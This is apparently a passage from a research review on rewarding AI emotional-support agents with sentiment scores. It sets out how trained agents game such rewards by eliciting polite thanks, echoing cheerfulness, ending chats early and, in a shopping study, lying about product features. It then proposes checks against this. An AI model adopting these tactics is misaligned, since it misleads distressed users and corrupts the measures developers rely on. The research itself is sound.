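The classifier's instructions also limit what its scores can mean, because it must ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. One example in the instructions is "I feel such peace thinking about death", which it should rate as positive. This is a consistent way to describe tone, but it would be dangerous as a reward for a support agent because someone planning suicide could write the same sentence.

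Anthropic says that its analysis measures the language people use in single conversations, not their emotional states, and that it can't claim lasting benefits. It also notes that people may describe a problem in their first messages and discuss it in more neutral language later, which could explain some of the rise. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, Anthropic's researchers repeated that they had measured only expressed sentiment and called the results preliminary.

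Anthropic finds it reassuring that conversations showed no clear negative spirals. This is reasonable for conversations that lasted, but the sentiment analysis would not include someone who became upset and left after four messages.

### Studies that also asked people how they felt

OpenAI and MIT combined text classifiers with questionnaires in two related papers. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection towards the chatbot or requests for support, and compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered many of the classifiers more often, so the classifiers were detecting something that users recognised. But the researchers asked people how they saw and used ChatGPT, not whether a conversation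 had made them feel better.

The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to answering this question. It reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Participants rated their emotional state before and after each daily session and answered questions about loneliness and dependence every week. The researchers also used VADER to score the sentiment of the conversations, so they could have tested whether people who wrote more positively felt better afterwards, but their main results don't include that comparison.

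The results they report give little reason to equate warm language with benefit. ChatGPT responded with empathy in 47% of its messages to people who typed, compared with 43% for an expressive voice and 29% for a neutral voice. Yet people who typed ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who used either voice, after adjusting for time spent. Typing also differs from speaking in many ways besides the amount of empathy.

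In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions that varied in warmth, from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They never found the friendlier versions noticeably more helpful. Their mood rose briefly after chats, but the month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health. The participants were a cross-section of the population, so many had little distress to relieve, and the result might be different for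 people seeking support. Still, the findings suggest that measuring right after a conversation can make an agent look more useful than it is.

But lasting relief is possible. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in a control group. The advantage was smaller than after a week, but still statistically significant.

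The control group improved about three quarters as much as the group that used the chatbot, so much of the recovery would probably have happened anyway. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the chatbot with all of it. Some of the rise in sentiment during conversations with Claude might likewise have happened without Claude.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a wider analysis of 32 randomised trials in which the effects also faded. The analysis found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of the trials had no follow-up after eight weeks, so the long-term result may partly reflect a lack of data.

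None of these trials was designed to test whether positive wording predicts relief. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) has suitable measurements, but from only 60 adults, who discussed a recent source of stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks. They rated their mood before and after each chat and completed a stress questionnaire after every fourth chat. The same measurements from more people could show whether positive wording goes with a brief lift in mood, a lasting fall in stress, or neither.

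### A test that ESConv would allow

The ESConv projects described earlier did not directly compare seekers' wording with their ratings of their own distress. Kim and colleagues came closest. Their language model's estimates of emotional intensity had a correlation of 0.345 with seekers' ratings, or about 12% of shared variance, which is similar to the link in Faust and colleagues' therapy sessions. But a language model that estimates intensity is different from a classifier that detects joy.

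A direct test would be simple. Let $b_i$ be seeker $i$'s emotional intensity before the chat, $a_i$ the intensity afterwards, and $s_i$ the joy score of the seeker's last few messages. Researchers could then estimate

$$a_i=\alpha+\beta\,b_i+\gamma\,s_i+\varepsilon_i$$

A negative $\gamma$ would mean that, among seekers who started out equally distressed, those who wrote more joyfully at the end felt better. The researchers could then remove thanks and farewells and repeat the analysis. If $\gamma$ shrank to almost zero, the joy score had mainly been measuring politeness.

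A second test could compare each star rating a seeker gave with the joy score of that seeker's next message. Both would be measured relative to the seeker's own averages, as Vartiainen and colleagues did with symptoms. The stars measure helpfulness, not relief, but this test is closer to how a reward works because both score individual replies.

With more than 1,000 conversations, the first test would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.09. A weak result would still be hard to interpret, because of ESConv's filter for conversations that had gone well. When a dataset leaves out part of the range, correlations shrink. If the filter reduces the standard deviation to a fraction $k$ of its original size, a correlation $r$ becomes

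$$r'=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

For instance, with $k=0.6$, a correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.19. The star ratings have a similar problem because so many of them are fives.

### Polite endings

People often end a conversation with thanks, good wishes or a phrase such as "sounds good". Vartiainen and colleagues point out that such a phrase can signal agreement without any strong positive feeling.

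Comparisons between the beginning and end of a conversation are especially likely to be affected by this. Suppose someone sends six messages. The first describes a problem and scores −0.5 on Anthropic's scale, the next four score 0, and the last says thank you and scores 0.5. If each message counts equally, the first three average −0.17 and the last three average 0.17. Sentiment has risen by 0.33, although the person may feel the same.

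A farewell takes a few seconds of a 50-minute therapy session and barely changes the average sentiment, but it makes up a sixth of what a person writes in a six-message chat. Results from therapy sessions may therefore overstate how reliable sentiment is in short chats with a support agent.

### When useful talk sounds worse

Talking about something painful can make a person's language more negative before it helps them. The best-known evidence comes from research on expressive writing, in which people write about upsetting experiences for several days. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, students who wrote about both the facts and their feelings were in a worse mood immediately afterwards than students who wrote about trivial topics, but made fewer visits to the student health centre over the following months. Later reviews found that the average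 benefit of such writing is small, but the experiment shows that an immediate measure can suggest harm when a later one suggests benefit.

Even a reward based on the end of a conversation could miss such a benefit, which might take weeks to appear.

Therapy research offers some support for letting people express negative feelings. Faust and colleagues cite a study in which clients' functioning improved more when the negative emotion in their words matched the negative emotion they reported. An agent that taught people to sound cheerful would weaken that match.

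Among the Talkspace clients, however, more negative wording tended to come before worse symptoms. Both findings can be true if painful disclosure helps when it is brief and leads to progress, while weeks of negative language usually mean someone is still struggling. A classifier that scores a single message can't distinguish these cases.

### Would the link survive training?

Given the correlation of −0.31, an agent that raises sentiment by one standard deviation would lower distress by 0.31 standard deviations only if it raised sentiment by relieving distress, or in some other way that relieved it equally well. Nobody in the therapy sessions was rewarded for making clients sound positive, so the clients' wording could reflect how they felt. A trained agent can also raise the score by prompting users to be more polite or to echo its own cheerfulness.

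Measuring the correlation again after training might not reveal the problem. Suppose that a user's sentiment score is

$$S=a+bR+e$$

where $R$ is relief, $e$ is everything else that differs between users, and $a$ is the same for everyone. If the agent learns to get one extra thank-you from every user, $a$ goes up. The correlation between $S$ and $R$ stays exactly the same, because users who feel more relief still score higher than the others. But the average score has risen and the average relief has not.

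If the trick works on only some users, the correlation does fall. If it adds variance that is unrelated to relief and $v$ times the score's original variance, the correlation drops from $r$ to $r/\sqrt{1+v}$. If $v=1$, which doubles the variance, a correlation of 0.31 would fall only to 0.22, and a developer could easily attribute that drop to a different group of users.

In Jaques and colleagues' live tests with general chatbots, positive replies were associated with users' approval before training. Training then increased positive replies but lowered approval.

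## How can gaming be detected and reduced?

An agent that prompts every user for an extra thank-you can look successful if the developer tracks only the average emotion score and its correlation with relief. The checks below work best as comparisons between the trained agent and the model it started from, with users randomly assigned to one or the other.

### Removing the thanks

The easiest check is to delete thanks, farewells, good wishes and stock courtesies such as "sounds good" from users' replies, then run the classifier again. Whoever makes the deletions should not know which agent the user was talking to.

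In an invented example, a user writes, "Thank you so much, you've been lovely. I still don't know how I'll pay the rent." The classifier gives the whole reply a joy score of 0.70, but only 0.10 without the first sentence. Suppose that all replies containing thanks score 0.70, all others score 0.10, and every reply scores 0.10 once courtesies are removed. Suppose also that training raises the share of replies containing thanks from 30% to 70%.

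| Invented figures | Starting model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies containing thanks | 30% | 70% |
| Average joy score | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Average joy score without courtesy phrases | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average score has nearly doubled, but what users write about their own situation is no more joyful than before.

A flat stripped score is a warning sign of gaming but not proof, because people can improve without sounding happier, as the Talkspace clients did. The score can also rise without the user feeling relief, because the deletions would leave in replies that echo the agent's enthusiasm, such as "What a brilliant idea!" Some replies consist only of "thanks" and leave no text to score, so the developer should report their share separately.

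### A classifier that took no part in training

An agent can also exploit the quirks of one particular classifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this kind of problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second model, the proxy, on its judgements. When they trained an agent on the proxy alone, too much training eventually lowered the gold score, an effect they call overoptimisation.

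A developer can adapt the design by holding back a second emotion classifier, ideally one trained on different data, and stopping training when its scores no longer rise with those of the reward classifier. But the gold model's scores in the experiment were correct by definition, whereas a second emotion classifier only estimates emotion from the same words. Both classifiers will probably give "thank you so much" a high score, so this check can reveal when the agent is exploiting one classifier's quirks, but not when users are just being polite.

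The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a trained system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts as well. For a support agent, an adversarial prompt could be a scripted seeker who stays polite but doesn't feel any better. A good agent would keep trying to find out what is wrong, while one that had learned to elicit thanks might end the conversation with a pleasant goodbye.

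### Counting what the agent does

In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, simple counts showed that the moderate version said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions, although Han and colleagues had noticed no reward hacking in its conversations.

Such counts also need little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

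$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

messages from each version, if the messages are independent. The moderate version's rise in "bye", from 0.72% to 2.0%, needs about 1,300. The aggressive version's rise in hearts, from 0.100% to 0.128%, needs about 230,000. A developer can therefore see this side effect long before being able to measure the benefit.

Changes of subject are harder to count, because someone has to judge whether a reply stays on the subject the user raised. The developer could do this without live users by giving both versions the same stored messages about painful events, such as a funeral, and having people or a language model judge the replies. The counts are most useful if the developer keeps them out of the reward, since an agent that loses reward for writing "bye" may learn to write "take care" instead.

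These checks are needed even if the predictor has been accurate in the past. Han and colleagues used a predictor to score ten earlier models' replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But none of those models had been trained directly on hearts, and a model that has been may have learned what the predictor overrates.

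### Asking the same person later

The most informative check is to ask users again after they have had time to see whether the conversation helped. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 real people and two shopping assistants. One assistant was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after learning more about how the purchase had turned out.

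Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to find out from the assistant which product met it. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Ratings used in training | First rating | Second rating | Benefit to the customer | Regret rate |
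|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. The assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would have thought the assistants equally good. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those ratings had no significant correlation with the benefit.

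A support service could ask users the next day, and again after a month, how upset they still are about the problem they brought. If the trained agent scores higher than its starting model on sentiment but not on these reports, the extra positive sentiment probably came from users being polite or echoing the agent. Most people recover somewhat anyway, so only the difference between the two agents is informative. Users who felt let down may also be less likely to answer, so it helps to compare the two agents' response rates.

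### Keeping the weight low

If the checks reveal gaming, the simplest change to the reward is to give sentiment less weight. In the earlier model of relief, courtesy and echo, each part of the score rises by its variance divided by $\beta$. Multiplying the sentiment reward by a weight $w$ multiplies all three rises by $w$, so a low weight reduces the gaming and the benefit in the same proportion.

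There is a good argument for adding a small sentiment term to a reward for helpfulness. An agent can often choose between several replies that are about equally helpful, and a small weight $w$ on sentiment favours the warmest. If the agent is already close to the best policy for helpfulness, its gain in warmth grows in proportion to $w$, while its loss of helpfulness grows only in proportion to $w^2$. A small weight should therefore make replies warmer with little loss of helpfulness.

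Meta's results fit this loosely. Tripling the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly tripled the gain in hearts, from 9.7% to 28%, while the drop in the helpfulness score grew about fourfold, from 4% to 16%. Under a squared law, the drop would have grown ninefold. The lower weight gained slightly more hearts relative to the helpfulness lost, but two data points can't establish a law, and the 9.7% is very uncertain.

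When Pang and colleagues selected replies likely to get a joyful response, controversial replies fell by half. Zhu and colleagues found that training for emotional skill did little harm to other abilities. Their smaller model's score on a mathematics test fell from 70.0 to 67.9, and its scores for science, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points.

A small sentiment term with a KL penalty therefore looks like a reasonable way to improve a general chatbot's tone, although the penalty alone has proved inadequate against reward hacking, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The case is weaker for a support agent, because much of its job is finding out what is wrong, and even the moderate weight halved the number of follow-up questions.

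Meta's heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, since users seldom like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Limits instead of weights

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, start from the idea that a reward is useful only up to a certain score, the "proxy point", after which raising it makes the text worse. They find this point for each reward and train the agent to reach it and stop. In their best-performing method, the agent stays as close as it can to the starting model $\rho$ while hitting every target:

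$$\max_\pi\;-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)=\theta_i\ \text{ for every reward } i$$

Here $v_i$ is the average of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point. Training enforces the target with a weight $\xi_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, that changes as training goes on:

$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. If the target for joy is 0.40 and the agent averages 0.30, the weight on joy goes up. If the agent averages 0.50, the weight goes down and can become negative, so that extra joy costs the agent reward.

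The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the wording of the human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Performance was scored by averaging other automatic measures of text quality and variety, without human ratings. The constrained method beat a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the reward targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. The two rewards affected each other, so the best pair of targets differed from the targets found for each reward alone.

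Setting a target level of joy would remove a support agent's incentive to be ever more cheerful. But the agent could still reach the target by eliciting thanks instead of relief or, if the target is an average, by delighting half its users and leaving the rest in despair. To find the right target, the developer also needs to measure relief, the true goal, at least occasionally.

A developer could instead set a minimum for another objective. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) distinguishes soft objectives, whose weights the developer chooses, from hard ones, whose weights rise during training until the agent meets the requirement. In a support agent, sentiment could be soft and safety hard. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only while the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a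 goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not five in a row.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, with safety as the goal and a minimum helpfulness score of −0.647. The starting policy scored −0.887 for helpfulness. After training, it scored −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on new data, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to about −1.60. So minimums of this kind can work, at least as measured by the helpfulness score. But learned models supplied both scores, and an agent might meet a helpfulness minimum by exploiting errors in the helpfulness model.

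*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty that applies only above a threshold $d$:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,\max(0,\;C-d)$$

where $C$ is the average cost and $\lambda$ is fixed. A developer could leave farewells free up to the starting model's rate and charge for the excess. This suits gaming that the developer already knows about. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that recognises emotions learned to list a great many emotion words, because extra synonyms cost it nothing and each extra word gave it another chance of matching the right answer. The team added a penalty for long lists, but only after noticing the habit.

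### Several scores at once

A developer can also run several emotion classifiers and use the lowest of their scores as the reward. If each of three classifiers has a 10% chance of overrating some odd phrase, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate it only 0.1% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that combining reward models reduces overoptimisation, in a setup where a larger model again stood in for people.

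Combining classifiers won't help with errors they share. If three classifiers score a polite "Thank you so much" at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, taking the lowest score still gives 0.85, however unhappy the user is.

Scorers that measure different things offer more protection. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot with one reward model for empathy and another for sounding human. When they trained the human-likeness model on single messages without context, it favoured replies that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation. They therefore added examples with the user's last message swapped for one from another conversation, so that the model could no longer judge by style alone. A scorer trained this way should catch MoEL's congratulations to someone who had just lost a job, but it would not catch flattery that fits the conversation.

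EIBench's separate scores for mood and relationship follow the same principle, but its reward averages them. An agent that wins the user's full trust without improving their mood gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as an agent that scores 0.5 on both. Using the lower of the two scores would prevent a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other.

*MICA* (2026) tracks three needs: to have someone understand the situation, to have someone share the feeling, and to get help moving forward. It treats them as coordinates, with the origin meaning that the agent has met all three. Its reward includes the reduction in distance from the origin after each reply:

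$$r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t$$

Suppose one user starts at a distance of 2 and stays there after a useless reply, while another starts at 10 and moves to 7 after a good reply. A reward based on distance alone would favour the useless reply, because 2 is closer than 7. Rewarding the reduction in distance instead gives 0 to the useless reply and 3 to the good one. This stops an agent from earning credit merely because a user arrived in a good state, but the coordinates are still a scorer's estimates, and an agent can learn what changes them.

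### Judging a reply by its consequences

The method behind the better shopping assistant, hindsight simulation, changes when the evaluator gives a rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rating comes only after that. Liang and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of beliefs. If $U(s)$ is the value to the customer when the facts are $s$, the two kinds of rating approximate

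$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(s\mid\text{chat})}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s)}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the chat and $P$ is a prediction of the facts made without using the chat. An assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the customer too optimistic, for instance by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The same lie leaves the predicted facts in $V_{\text{later}}$ unchanged.

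This is the most promising change to the reward in general, because it removes the incentive to mislead, and real people benefited. It is harder to apply to emotional support, because how a seeker feels tomorrow may well depend on what the agent said today, whereas a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant says about it. Any prediction of relief must therefore take the conversation into account, which lets the agent influence the prediction. A simulator that overrates reassurance in the moment may also predict that the reassurance will last.

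Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, applied a different form of hindsight to ESConv. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests what the supporter should have said earlier. Another model writes how the conversation might then have continued, and a language model scores the result, using examples from the dataset as a guide. The agent trains on both the original and the rewritten conversations. The ESConv scores are based on seekers' own ratings of their distress, so they are a much better starting point than joy in a message.

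The rewritten endings are still guesses. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary language models made the other person too agreeable, so they used a model trained on the real conversations instead. For some endings, they used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of those conversations.

They also tested the method on a task with a clear outcome, persuading people to give up to $2 to charity. Simulated users gave 85 cents on average after talking to the hindsight agent, 21 cents more than after talking to an agent trained on invented conversations. Fifteen real users gave 57 cents with the hindsight agent, only 5 cents more than with the other agent, which could easily be chance. The simulated group included more sceptics, which may partly explain why the gap between the agents was larger in that group.

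### A proposal for emotional constraints

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, bring constraints and emotional signals together for mental health and addiction services. Their agent chooses among supportive actions, based on the user's background, history and estimated emotion. The reward is

$$R=w_{\text{eng}}\,r_{\text{eng}}+w_{\text{emo}}\,r_{\text{emo}}-w_{\text{safety}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{violation}\}$$

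where $r_{\text{eng}}$ stands for the user's engagement, $r_{\text{emo}}$ for how well the action suits the user's emotion, and the last term is a fixed charge for a safety violation. In addition, the total expected cost of emotional or ethical harm must stay below a limit $d$. A multiplier rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

All of this is conceptual, and the paper reports no results, although its conclusion mentions "our experiments". Its worked example has two emotional states, two actions and symbols in place of numbers, and its experiments section describes a simulation that someone could run. Moskovitz and colleagues, among others, have tested constrained training, but those tests did not involve emotional harm.

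The plan's strength is that it limits harm rather than letting enough engagement outweigh it. It also includes sensible comparisons, such as an agent with an emotional penalty but no constraint.

The proposed measurements are weaker. The engagement rate is the share of turns on which the agent chooses to engage, so an agent could score 100% by always engaging. Emotional alignment requires the user's emotion and the agent's action to have the same sign, which resembles SUPPORTER's reward for matching the seeker's tone. In the simulation, the user's emotion improves with a set probability whenever the agent engages sensitively. An agent that did well there would have learned a rule written into the simulation, which may not hold for people.

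The proposal also suggests estimating emotion from signals such as the sentiment of the user's text. If a distressed user seems content because they said thanks, the estimated cost will be low and the constraint will not take effect.

### Why a more accurate classifier is not a cure

Better classifiers fix some mistakes. A classifier that scored "less overwhelm" as positive would not penalise an agent for helping, and one that detected sarcasm would not reward an agent for annoying someone. Coste and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation persisted whatever the size of the proxy model or its training data, although larger models and more data can reduce it.

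The limit for emotion rewards is more basic. Let $S$ be the classifier's score, $A$ the emotion that the text really expresses, and $R$ the relief the person feels, all on the same scale. Then

$$S-R=(S-A)+(A-R)$$

A more accurate classifier reduces only $S-A$, the error in reading the text. If a user writes "Thank you, that was really kind" out of politeness, even a perfect classifier will find gratitude, and $A-R$ will be as large as before.

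A more accurate classifier could even increase the reward for gaming. If a classifier misses half of all thank-yous, an agent that prompts users for thanks is rewarded for only half of those it receives, whereas a perfect classifier would reward all of them.

A language model that reads the whole conversation can do better than the emotion classifier if developers instruct it to estimate the user's relief and discount politeness. The improvement would come from estimating relief instead of detecting positive emotion, and developers would still have to compare the estimates with users' own reports.
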